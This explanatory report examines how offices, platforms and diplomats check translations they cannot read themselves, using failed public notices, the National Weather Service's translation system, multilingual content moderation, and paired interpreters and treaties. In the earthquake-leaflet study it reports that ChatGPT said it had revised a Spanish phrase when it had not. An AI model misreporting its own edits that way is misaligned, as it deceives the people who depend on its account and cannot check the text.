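Unlike a mistranslated asylum statement, which harms one applicant, a mistranslated public notice can mislead everyone who reads that language. An office that publishes in ten languages may have staff who read only two of them. Because the office writes the English original, it can use the checks available to any sender, such as back-translation. But it can't see when a strange sentence confuses its readers, and in an emergency it may have only minutes to check.

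### Three failed notices

In 2021 the Virginia Department of Health wrote on its website that the COVID-19 vaccine was not required. The site used Google Translate to offer versions in more than 90 languages, and the Spanish version read "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary", according to WRIC, a Richmond television station. Students at George Mason University noticed the wording, and their teacher, a member of the state's vaccination advisory group, raised it there, according to the American Translators Association. The department replied that many Spanish speakers read the sentence as intended. The reply is partly fair, because "necesaria" can mean "required", but a hesitant reader could easily take the sentence as a reason to skip the vaccine. The Spanish page later explained that the vaccine would not be compulsory and that the department recommended it.

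MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* reports that the Virginia Department of Health translated critical vaccine information mainly through Google Translate and three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. The department tells website visitors that it accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of Google's output. Students happened to catch an error in the Spanish translation, but a similar one in Amharic could have stayed online for months.

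After the remains of Typhoon Merbok damaged homes in western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate notices about disaster aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. KYUK (2023), a public radio station in the region, found that speakers of these languages could not understand the translations. Where the English read "State News Desk", the supposed Yup'ik meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". One Iñupiaq brochure used the script of Inuktitut, a Canadian language, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

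The linguist Gary Holton traced the Yup'ik phrases to folklore recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. Thiessen (2023), in *Your husband is a polar bear, skinny*, reports that Holton searched an online archive and found many matches. Holton concluded that someone had copied words from the collection and put them in random order. The company's chief executive did not tell reporters how this happened.

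A FEMA spokesman told KYUK he had been suspicious from the beginning because the Iñupiaq looked like hieroglyphics to him. But he could not read Yup'ik, and the notices still went to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. FEMA says nobody lost aid because of them. Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent* (2023) reported that the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office had opened an investigation. FEMA later changed some of its policies, according to KYUK (2025).

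The third notice was a 2008 road sign meant to keep lorries off a residential road in Swansea, Wales. Welsh road signs carry both English and Welsh, so council officials emailed the English text to the council's in-house translation service, according to Bdaily (2010). They printed the Welsh reply on the sign, but it was an automatic message saying that the translator was out of the office and asking for any work to be sent in. The council learned this when Welsh speakers pointed it out, Agence France-Presse (2008) reported.

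| Notice | Source of the faulty text | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia vaccine page, 2021 | Google Translate | Students who read Spanish |
| Alaska aid notices, 2022 | A translation company, apparently copying from old folklore | Speakers of the languages, including KYUK's translator |
| Swansea road sign, 2008 | A translator's automatic email reply | Welsh speakers who saw the sign |

Only the Virginia error came from translation software. In Alaska and Swansea, the offices asked people to translate, and staff were just as unable to judge the translations. Simple checks would probably have exposed both errors. FEMA could have typed a sentence from the notices into a search engine, as Holton did with the archive. Staff in Swansea could have phoned any Welsh speaker and asked what the sign meant. Comparing the two texts by eye would not have helped in Swansea, because the English and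 the Welsh were each two short sentences.

### An earthquake leaflet tested on readers

In those cases a speaker of the language could see the fault immediately. Other errors are harder to see because the translation reads well, and they lead the reader to do the wrong thing. Ayvazyan and colleagues looked for such errors in Australian instructions on surviving an earthquake. They had ChatGPT-4o translate the English into Chinese and Spanish with a one-line prompt. They then picked out the passages that looked faulty and shortened the text from 892 words to 442, keeping those passages. About 60 Chinese-speaking translation students in Melbourne and 55 Spanish-speaking students in Tarragona read the translations without the English and answered questions about what to do.

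The English instruction began "Drop to the ground", meaning to get low enough to crawl under a table. ChatGPT used the Chinese verb "趴下", which can also mean to lie face down, a position that could be dangerous in an earthquake. Readers of the Chinese accepted a picture of someone lying face down in about half of their answers. Readers of the Spanish did so in only 4 of 76 answers, because the translation used "agáchate", which means to crouch or squat.

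The table gives the results for the other instructions.

| English instruction | Language | What the translation conveyed | Readers who understood it as meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway | Spanish | Do not use a door | 44% |
| Do not use a doorway | Chinese | Do not use the doorway, in an unusual phrase | 66% |
| Hold on | Spanish | Hold on, with no object | 79% |
| Take cover | Chinese | Take cover, in a word common in war games | 94% |
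| Proceed cautiously (in a car, afterwards) | Spanish | Continue with caution | 25% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | Chinese | Keep a simple to-do list | 46% |

The doorway sentence warned against sheltering under a weak door frame. Some Spanish readers thought it told them not to open a door, and others not to walk through one. The misreading of "proceed cautiously" was more common but less dangerous, since most of those readers would have stayed in the parked car.

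These percentages probably overstate the problem. The researchers had concentrated the faults, and multiple-choice questions can suggest misreadings that readers would not have thought of themselves. They also didn't ask readers of the English the same questions, and some of those readers might have misunderstood "do not use a doorway" too. On the other hand, translation students read more carefully than most people would during an emergency.

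The researchers then asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and revise its translation accordingly. The new versions had shorter sentences and more bullet points. "Door" became "door frame" in Spanish, and the to-do list became a checklist of safety steps in Chinese, but the Chinese for "drop" stayed the same. ChatGPT also wrote that it had changed the Spanish for "proceed cautiously" when it had not. An office that can't read Spanish could discover this only by comparing the two files. Ayvazyan and colleagues judged the revisions a marked improvement but did not report asking readers the questions again.

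The students in Spain could read both texts, but only 13% changed the word for "doorway" when they corrected the first translation with the English beside them. An office that relies on one bilingual volunteer could easily miss the error too. By April 2025 ChatGPT was translating "doorway" correctly without the extra prompt, but it still had trouble with "drop".

### The National Weather Service system

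Weather reports are easier for software to translate than most public notices, because forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat many of the same sentences. Canada used the Météo system to translate them from 1977 to 2001. According to Ayvazyan and colleagues, it handled about 80% of the material and sent the rest to human translators.

Bilingual forecasters at the US National Weather Service translated on top of their ordinary work until 2021, when the agency began a programme to automate the job. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025) describe the system that followed in *From Binary to Bilingual*. Several of them work for the agency or for LILT, which supplies the software, so theirs is an insider's account.

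The agency first tried the software on hurricane bulletins at its office in San Juan, Puerto Rico. LILT's program drafted the Spanish, and a bilingual forecaster had an hour to correct it before the system sent it out. When someone marked a sentence as reviewed, the program stored the translation and reused it whenever the same English sentence came up again. By 2023, translating a public advisory took 5 to 7 minutes, down from 45 to 60.

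LILT's own score for the program rose to 99%. It measures how closely the program's predicted words match the human editor's final choices, so it would also rise if editors became less careful.

Staff also found that Spanish vocabulary differs among readers. The San Juan office had always called a thunderstorm a "tronada", a word that Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise. The agency switched to "tormenta eléctrica", which all of them understood. An error score or a back-translation into English would probably not have revealed the problem, because both terms mean "thunderstorm".

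For urgent warnings, the system can publish a translation that nobody has read. It uses approved sentences where it can and generates new translations for the rest. LILT does not score this output, so the agency uses a separate program to translate each text back into the source language and scoring software to compare the result with the original.

The scores can be misleading. For the title "Tropical Weather Outlook", the system's Spanish was identical to the human translator's, while its French differed from the human version. But the French did better on four of the five scores, because it was translated back into English as "Tropical weather forecast" and the Spanish as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". A reviewer who read only English and trusted the scores would have queried the Spanish instead of the French. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out that some of these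 scores are unreliable on such short phrases.

Readers see a notice that the text may contain errors and omissions and that the English is the authorised version. They can click a thumbs-down to send the translation to a human reviewer. That works for clumsy sentences, but a reader has no reason to click when a translated warning reads smoothly with a clause missing.

#### The halt in April 2025

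On 1 April 2025 the National Weather Service stopped its translations because its contract with LILT had lapsed. *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (O'Malley, 2025) reported that a spokesman called this a pause and declined to comment further. Ayvazyan and colleagues wondered whether the cause was the executive order that had made English the official language a month earlier. There is better evidence that the renewal was delayed by a new policy requiring department-level review of contracts above $100,000, which MeriTalk reported in *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps*. Grist notes that flash floods hit parts of Louisiana that month. The agency promised to restore the service by 28 April (Eos, 2025).

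The new contract cut the budget from about $1 million a year to $600,000, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). It also barred work on new languages before April 2026 and left the agency little room to improve the existing models. The agency asked for no money for the project in its 2026 budget because it was waiting for guidance on the language order, Smart Cities Dive reported.

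By December 2025, about a quarter of National Weather Service forecast offices offered translations in Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French or Samoan, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO found that the project had no measurable goals and recommended a new plan, which the agency agreed to write. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 offices and up to 12 languages, while GAO's report lists 36 offices and five languages. The two may define participation differently.

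A good translation also has to reach people. MeriTalk notes that the translated warnings are on a separate website, behind several menus. People get phone alerts without having to search for them, and the Weather Service sends its own in English and Spanish. But between 2019 and 2024, state and local authorities, which order evacuations, sent most of their alerts only in English. A Spanish speaker could therefore get a flood warning in Spanish but an evacuation order only in English.

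### A working procedure

An office can do most of the work before any emergency, starting with the English. Ayvazyan and colleagues write that if they had two years to build a system, they would put most of the effort into how officials draft the original. "Drop, cover and hold on" is memorable in English, but a translator can't tell from it how to drop or what to hold. Ayvazyan and colleagues suggest "sit" where there is no table and "crawl" where there is one. Similarly, "Do not shelter in a doorway" is clearer than "Do not use a doorway", and Virginia could have written "You do not have to get the vaccine, but we recommend it".

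The same kinds of emergencies recur, so the office can write templates for floods, fires or unsafe water and have a qualified translator check them once. Staff then fill in only the place and time, which should go on separate lines, such as "Area: Riverside", because in many languages the ending of a place name changes with its role in the sentence. US phone companies must support template alerts in 13 languages besides English, and in American Sign Language, by June 2028, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Celebrates Expansion of Multilingual Emergency Alerts*. An office should also keep its own copy of approved translations so that routine warnings can go out even if a contract lapses.

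Next, the office should test each template on people who read the language. It can ask them what they would do and have them choose from numbered pictures, as the earthquake researchers did for "drop". Staff can then mark the answers without knowing the language. If a third of readers misunderstand a sentence, as happened with the Chinese doorway sentence, there is an 87% chance that at least one of five testers will get it wrong. If one in ten misunderstand it, the chance is only 41% with five testers, but 88% with 20.

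A named person who reads both languages should then approve and date the text. In the discussion after the earthquake experiment, a student in Spain cited the late and vague warnings before the deadly 2024 floods in Valencia and argued that people who write such messages need a personal stake in getting them right. A manager who can't read the translation can sign only to confirm that the checks took place.

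Each notice also needs a way for readers to report errors in their own language, such as a phone number or email address that reaches someone with authority to change the text. When a correction comes in, staff must fix the stored template as well as the published notice, or the same error will go out in the next flood. They also need to tell the people who received the wrong version.

How much of this is possible depends on the time available. Ayvazyan and colleagues compare the choice to triage in a hospital. A reasonable scheme would be:

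| Time before publication | What to publish | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes (a tornado, a failing dam) | An approved template with the place and time filled in, and the English attached | Staff compare names and numbers; a bilingual reader checks the notice afterwards |
| An hour or two (a spreading fire) | A template, plus machine translation of new details | A reader on call checks the instructions first and the description second |
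| Days (how to claim aid) | A full translation of rewritten English | A qualified translator, then test readers, then the person who signs |

The hardest case is an urgent message that no template covers. A clumsy machine translation of "The river is rising fast in Riverside" still alerts people, and staff can check the place name by eye. Machine-translating an instruction is riskier, since a wrong word can send a family towards the water. If the office has only minutes, it can machine-translate the description of the danger and use instructions that a translator has already approved.

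## Moderating posts in languages the moderator cannot read

A social media company has to judge posts in far more languages than its reviewers can read. Other people wrote the posts, so the company cannot reword them, as an office translating its own flood warning can. Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules, and then removing them, showing them to fewer people or leaving them up. A mistranslation can lead a moderator to remove a post that breaks no rules, or to leave a threat up for the person it targets.

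### From a flagged post to a decision

Moderation of a post usually begins when another user reports it or software flags it. The software may match the post to something the platform has already removed, or a classifier may estimate how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), its AI then typically leaves the post alone, demotes it or removes it, and also selects posts for human review. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to publish such reports.

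If nobody on duty reads the language, the platform can either have a multilingual model, trained on many languages at once, score the original post or translate the post for a human reviewer. The first option produces no translation that a person could check for errors. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), a policy lead at an American company explained that the platform's built-in translator might put a Tamil post into English before a moderator in India saw it. Reviewers did not always learn what the original language was. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports that another company machine-translated Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages, into Spanish for review.

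Moderators reported having to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. Over seven working hours, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each, too little time to back-translate a post or look up a word.

The table shows where a post can lose its meaning on the way.

| Feature of the post | Where the meaning goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | When software identifies the language and splits up the text | Tamil typed in Latin letters with English words in the same sentence |
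| Dialect | In the translation or the score, if the model learned mostly from another variety | Tunisian or Moroccan Arabic |
| Slang and code words | In the translation, which may be literal or neutral | A watermelon emoji standing for Palestine |
| Irony | In the translation, or when the reviewer takes a correct translation literally | The Persian joke that Google turned into "When will you taste America?" |
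| Quotation | In the judgment, when the reviewer or model treats quoted words as the writer's own | A screenshot of abuse that the victim posts to expose it |

Even with a perfect translation, the reviewer would still have to work out who is speaking, because a victim's screenshot of abuse has the same English translation as the abuse itself. A slur may also have no equivalent in the reviewer's language. Former Quechua moderators said that harmful posts stayed up because their rules were in Spanish and no Spanish term matched the insult.

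Hiring a moderator who reads the language does not fully solve the problem, because they may not know every dialect well. A Tunisian moderator may have to judge posts from the Gulf, written in a less familiar dialect of Arabic, and some varieties of Quechua are very different from each other.

### What users and moderators report

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, began studying this problem before the current models existed. Its report *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) reviews language models that analyse posts in languages other than English, and includes no new experiment. Nicholas and Bhatia argued that models trained mainly on English carry English assumptions into other languages. Much of the non-English text that developers collect from the web is machine-translated or badly scanned, so a model can learn translation errors as normal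 usage.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) then studied four languages in turn: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024) combined a survey of 143 users in Kenya and Tanzania with 23 interviews. The four studies surveyed 562 frequent users in total. Of these, 58% of the Tamil group, 42% of the Quechua group, 41% of the Maghrebi Arabic group and 22% of the Kiswahili group said platforms had removed or restricted their posts.

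These figures do not measure how many removals were mistakes, and there was no English-speaking group to compare with. Of the 83 Tamil users who had lost a post or had one restricted, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion and only one thought it did not understand Tamil. They were guessing, since they could not see how the decision was made. They may sometimes have been right, because platform staff told CDT that companies often comply with government requests to take posts down and give users little notice.

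A Tamil journalist reported people to a platform for writing "I'm going to kill you" in Tamil, and the platform replied that it had found no violation. When the journalist posted a screenshot of the abuse, the platform removed the screenshot. The journalist also said that platforms never took down caste slurs in Tamil, though they might remove a comparable Hindi word.

Platforms also removed posts that look harmless. A Sri Lankan Tamil journalist described a friend's photo of herself and another woman holding gloriosa lilies, captioned "We remember and resist". The lily is a symbol of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army that lost Sri Lanka's civil war, and of Tamil nationalism more widely. Another person said that pictures of shopfronts were removed because they showed the name Prabhakaran, which is common among Tamils and was the name of the Tigers' leader. Software that looks for symbols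 and names is a more likely cause of these removals than bad translation. But a reviewer who cannot read Tamil would have trouble correcting the software's mistakes, since a shop sign and a tribute can contain the same name.

All of these accounts come from users, and the companies did not explain their side. Quechua speakers gave a different sort of evidence. Some post in Quechua what they expect the platform to remove in Spanish, and they probably wouldn't keep doing this if the platform removed the Quechua posts too.

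### How many moderators read each language

Platforms have to publish how many moderators they have for the EU's official languages. The table uses Meta's figures for the first half of 2025. The reviewer counts cover both Facebook and Instagram, but the user counts cover only Facebook's monthly users in the countries where the language is official (Germany and Austria for German). The last column gives the share of automatic removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

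| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automatic removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 | 6.8% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |
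| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | under 333,000 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | under 1 million | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 3.4 million, most of whom post in English | none | 6.3% |

The ratios are rough, since many people in Latvia post in Russian and many in Malta post in English. Small languages are not always neglected, as Croatian shows. Three Latvian reviewers working 40 hours a week cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, so none is on duty for at least 48 hours. Maltese has no reviewer when the only one is on holiday.

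Meta's total is a misleading measure of European coverage. The table's source lists 7,932 reviewers for the EU's languages, but 5,199 of them work in Spanish or Portuguese, in teams that cover the whole world. That leaves 2,733 for the other 22 languages. Meta has about 4,600 more reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity, which it thinks reviewers can judge without knowing the language.

Meta reverses a removal mostly after someone complains and a second review finds in their favor. A low rate in the last column can mean few errors or few discovered errors, so the column does not reliably measure errors. Irish, with no reviewers, has one of the lowest rates, and Italian, with 343, has one of the highest.

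The number of moderators has since fallen. Meta reported about 5,900 for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today, which links the cut to Meta's plans to replace human moderators with AI. TikTok had 6,354 in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and none for Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024). It now has 3,738 for 189 million users, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks (*TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). Social Media Today reports that software carried out 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026 without human review.

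The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million entries from eight large platforms, found that software made the vast majority of the decisions and that the database lacks language-specific data, which might have shown whether Latvian speakers suffer more mistakes than German speakers. The EU's rules do not require platforms to count moderators for Tamil or Quechua.

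### Mistranslations that platforms publish

Platforms also show machine translations to readers, and these errors are easier to study because anyone can see them.

In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Facebook mistranslated the post into English as saying that the chief minister himself had died. His media adviser asked Meta in writing to switch off Kannada translation until it was reliable, and Meta apologised and said it had fixed the fault.

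In October 2023 Instagram's English translation of some users' profiles included the words "Palestinian terrorists", though the profiles had only the word "Palestinian", a flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". A user demonstrated the error in a video, and Meta apologised. In January 2020, when China's president Xi Jinping visited Myanmar, Facebook translated his name from Burmese as "Mr Shithole", including on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's leader. Journalists covering the visit noticed the error, and Facebook said it happened because his name was missing from its Burmese data.

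| Error | Who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A living politician declared dead, Kannada, 2025 | The politician's own office |
| "Terrorists" added to profiles, Arabic, 2023 | A user who tested a profile |
| A president's name turned into an insult, Burmese, 2020 | Journalists |

Two of the three errors concerned heads of government or state, with staff and reporters watching, and the third was so offensive that it spread on its own. A shopkeeper whose post about a funeral was translated as his own death notice would have to view his page in English to find out. Some moderators also see the output of the platform's built-in translator, so they probably encounter the same kind of errors, with no chief minister's office to point them out.

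### The case for relying on translation

A company that receives posts in hundreds of languages cannot keep a fluent reader on duty for each one, and a threat is often still recognizable in a crude translation. Company representatives gave Elswah and colleagues further reasons for uniform rules and for spreading posts among reviewers. They said uniform rules treat every user alike and make it harder for a government to press for local exceptions. One policy team member said that sending a South Asian post to a reviewer in Europe or Africa was meant to keep decisions consistent.

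The technology has also improved since these complaints. CDT's survey ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and the best systems now score far above an ordinary translation service in less-covered languages. A good 2026 model would very probably translate a Tamil death threat correctly, because it is a simple sentence.

It is less clear that the platforms' overall decisions have improved as much. Average scores are a poor guide to the slang and coded abuse that moderators have to judge, and abusers change their wording when it stops working. *Think Outside the Data*, by Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful posts in the same four languages, and traces the failures partly to methods designed around English. For instance, more training text would not fix a program that discards the spelling distinctions a language depends on.

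As with hospital leaflets, false alarms can make up a large share of flagged items when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 posts break the rules, and a classifier flags 9 of them along with 100 harmless posts. A reviewer working from translations has to recognize that those 100 are harmless. If mistranslations make 5 of them look like threats, and the reviewer judges the rest correctly, the platform removes 14 posts, more than a third of them harmless.

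The obvious test would be to give the same posts to fluent readers and to moderators who see only translations, and count how often the two groups disagree, but none of these studies did that. Meta could run it, since it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers, but the accuracy figures it publishes for each language are the reversal rates.

Platforms can also moderate posts in smaller languages without translating them. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, relies mainly on human moderators and gives them posts from their own countries. Elswah and colleagues found its users largely satisfied but doubt that the method would work for a platform a thousand times larger.

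### What an appeal gives the speaker

In the EU, someone whose post a platform removes can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by software alone. The Digital Services Act requires "appropriately qualified" staff to supervise these decisions, but does not say that they must read the language of the post. If the second reviewer relies on the same English translation as the first, they can check whether the first reviewer applied the rule correctly to that English, but not whether the translation is accurate.

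Meta's figures suggest that appeals are least likely to restore posts where wording matters most. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU got their post back in about 55% of appeals over nudity, but in 17% over bullying, 16% over violence and incitement, and 12% over hateful conduct. This may be partly because the first decisions on those posts were better, since software made 94% of the nudity removals but only 11% of those for violence. The second reviewer may also repeat the first one's misreading. Meta does not break appeals down by language, so its figures cannot be used to separate the two explanations. The median appeal on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours.

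Successfully challenging a decision to leave a post up is even harder. Of 1.9 million complaints by people who had reported content on Facebook, about 10% led to the content's removal.

A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body certified under the Act. These bodies decided 491 Facebook cases in that half-year and ruled against Meta in 295 of them, or 60%. Their rulings do not bind the platform, and Meta implemented them in 32% of disputes. A body whose staff read the language could discover a mistranslation, but the Act only requires each body to work in one official EU language, and Tamil is not an official EU language.

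Outside the EU, speakers of these languages often turn to local organisations that have a contact at the company. In the Maghreb, these groups read the dialect and can explain a post to staff who don't, though they complain that the company answers slowly or not at all. Layoffs may have removed some of the people they used to write to.

Elswah and colleagues want platforms to tell users which rule a post broke, whether a person or software decided, and whether the software was trained on the post's language. Platforms could also show them the translation that the reviewer read. Many Tamil speakers also read English, and one who saw that a tribute had been translated as a threat could explain the mistake in a sentence.

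## Diplomacy: why each side brings its own interpreter

When two leaders who share no language meet, each normally brings an interpreter, although one could translate for both. Governments negotiating with each other rarely let the other side choose the only translator, as people usually must when they deal with a platform, hospital or immigration office.

### How paired interpreting works

By the usual convention, each interpreter translates what their own side says. Suppose an American minister is talking to a Russian one. The American interpreter puts the American minister's words into Russian, while the Russian interpreter, who has heard the English, listens for mistakes. When the Russian minister answers, the interpreters swap roles. An error therefore has to get past a second interpreter who works for the other government.

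Each interpreter translates her own minister's words, so each minister hears the other through the other side's interpreter. An interpreter who has read her minister's briefing papers knows what he means by a vague phrase, and the listening minister's own interpreter can check her translation.

Diplomats often use consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter waits for the speaker to pause and then translates. The Alaska Court System's *Definitions and Terminology* recommends taking notes in this mode, and allows the interpreter to signal a speaker to stop before the passage gets too long to remember. In diplomacy, the notes also help officials write the memorandum of conversation, or "memcon", the account of the meeting that goes to the rest of the government.

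Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, has heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings and says that "the language is never the same", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Witkoff breaches diplomatic protocol by meeting Putin without US interpreter*. After every meeting, he checked with the interpreter that he had heard everything correctly. An official who knows no Russian can do this too, but only if the interpreter works for him.

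The State Department's Office of Language Services provides interpreters for U.S. diplomacy and for the president, according to MultiLingual's *5 Facts About Micronesia’s Chuukese Language*. The department's *Assignment of Interpreters to Official Visits and High-Level Meetings* (2004) required embassies to consult the office before choosing an interpreter for formal negotiations. The office's interpreters typically hold a top secret clearance, according to Middlebury's *The Ethics of Interpretation*.

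After a conversation, each government has its own account of what was said. Where the wording matters, the delegations also write a joint record of what they agreed, as minutes, a joint statement or a treaty, and translators from both sides compare the language versions before anyone signs. This can catch an error that both interpreters missed, because someone has to choose between "may" and "shall" in writing.

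### What the second interpreter is worth

Suppose an interpreter misstates 2% of the points in a meeting, and the other side's interpreter catches 70% of these errors. The share that remains is

0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.006, or 0.6%

If errors are independent, a single interpreter would get all 100 points of a meeting right about 13% of the time, and a pair would end with all of them right about 55% of the time.

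These numbers are invented, and the second would depend on who gains from the error. If the American interpreter accidentally makes the American offer sound more generous, the Russian interpreter has some reason to keep quiet, whereas she has good reason to query a slip that makes it sound worse. A written agreement catches many of the errors she might leave unreported, since the Americans have to read their own promise before they sign it.

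When both sides share one interpreter, the error rate stays at 2%. If that interpreter works for one of the governments, the other cannot notice when he softens a threat or leaves out a condition.

A single AI system interpreting for both sides works for neither, but nobody is checking it, and it can repeat a mistake in both directions. Suppose an American offers Ukraine security "assurances", which in English diplomatic usage are weaker than "guarantees". Ukrainian commonly uses one word, "harantii", for both. The Ukrainian minister hears "harantii" and says that his country accepts them. Because the system has the earlier English in its memory, it translates his reply as accepting the "assurances". Both sides hear what they expected, but they have agreed to different things. A Ukrainian interpreter who had heard the English could have warned her minister.

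Diplomats have had this problem even without translation software. When Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994, it signed the Budapest Memorandum, which uses "assurances" in English and "harantii" ("guarantees") in Ukrainian.

### Treaties that one side could not read

Nineteenth-century European diplomats seldom needed interpreters among themselves because they negotiated in French. Outside Europe, their governments signed treaties in languages that one party could not read. In two of these treaties, the language versions differed on the most important point.

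| Treaty | European text | Text in the other party's language |
|---|---|---|
| Wuchale, 1889, on Ethiopia's foreign relations | Italian: the emperor "consents to make use of" the Italian government | Amharic: the emperor may use the Italian government |
| Waitangi, 1840, on what the chiefs gave | English: "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | Māori: "te Kawanatanga katoa", all the governorship |
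| Waitangi, 1840, on what the chiefs kept | English: "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands and other property | Māori: "tino rangatiratanga", unqualified chieftainship |

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia and the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli signed the Treaty of Wuchale in May 1889. Italy read Article 17 as requiring Ethiopia to deal with other governments through Rome, which would make it an Italian protectorate. Menelik refused Italy's "protection". Negotiations failed and war followed, as Rubenson recounts in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964). Ethiopia defeated the Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

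The interpreting may not have been at fault. According to Giglio, in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1965), Menelik told Antonelli that he would not accept an obligation, and the two men agreed on an option. The Amharic text recorded this correctly. But Antonelli trusted spoken agreements more than written ones, and left the wording of the draft he had brought from Rome unchanged. Giglio also argues that Italy had wanted only to be Menelik's "postman", with more influence than other powers. Historians have disagreed about how innocent Antonelli was. On Giglio's account, a line-by-line comparison of the texts would have prevented the dispute where two competent interpreters would not.

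Article 19 made both the Amharic and Italian texts official on the grounds that they agreed perfectly. Only someone who read both languages could have seen that they did not. Any later translation can have the same problem. A rough English version, *Treaty of Wuchale*, has "can use" in Article 17, so a reader who relies on it would not understand what Italy was claiming.

At Waitangi in New Zealand, the missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the English draft overnight for William Hobson, who represented the British Crown. About 500 Māori chiefs eventually signed, nearly all on the Māori text. "Kāwanatanga" was a new word, formed from the English "governor", and the chiefs knew it mainly from the Bible. A chief could reasonably have thought he was letting the British govern their own settlers while he kept his authority over his people. The chiefs had no translator of their own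 to compare the texts.

Britain proclaimed sovereignty over the whole country within months, and Māori lost most of their land over the following decades. In 1975 New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate Māori claims against the Crown. Because the two versions of the treaty conflict, the law refers to its "principles", which are derived from both. In 2014 the tribunal concluded that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up their sovereignty. The argument continues, and in April 2025 parliament voted 112 to 11 against a bill that would have defined the principles in law.

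### When both texts count equally

Modern treaties often have several authentic texts, meaning versions that the parties have accepted as legally valid. Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs what happens if these texts differ.

All authentic texts of a treaty have equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. An ordinary translation made later has no such authority. Anyone interpreting the treaty presumes that its terms mean the same in every authentic text. If the texts appear to differ, they apply the usual methods: the ordinary meaning of the words in context, the treaty's purpose and, if necessary, the records of the negotiation. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts with that purpose in mind.

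The convention does not apply to older treaties, but its method would probably have favoured Menelik, if Giglio is right about what the negotiators agreed. The International Court of Justice resolved a similar conflict in 2001. The United States had executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, despite the court's order to delay. In the English text of the court's statute, such orders concern measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text uses "doivent être prises" ("must be taken"). The court decided, based on the statute's purpose, that its orders were binding.

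Judges can do this only after someone who reads both languages has noticed the difference, and only if the parties have a court to go to. Menelik found a simpler safeguard. In 1897, a year after Adwa, he and Britain agreed that a French translation both sides had accepted as adequate would settle any dispute over their English and Amharic texts.

### Talks with only the other side's interpreter

Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy to Vladimir Putin, relied on Kremlin interpreters at meetings with Putin on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April 2025, according to NBC News. NBC cited one American and two Western officials, all unnamed. The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports* notes that Witkoff does not speak Russian. One of the Western officials noted that Witkoff would not know what the Russians said to each other.

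The White House replied that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols in coordination with the State Department", according to RBC-Ukraine. That reply does not identify who interpreted. The White House did confirm an earlier case from July 2017, when Trump talked to Putin through the Russian interpreter at a dinner in Hamburg because the American interpreter there spoke Japanese.

Without an American interpreter in the room, Washington could not easily have found out if a Kremlin interpreter had misled Witkoff. The American record of the talks would depend on what Witkoff remembered of the Kremlin interpreter's English. McFaul called the arrangement "a very bad idea". Nobody has shown that an interpreter did mislead Witkoff, and one who cares about his reputation would have good reason not to.

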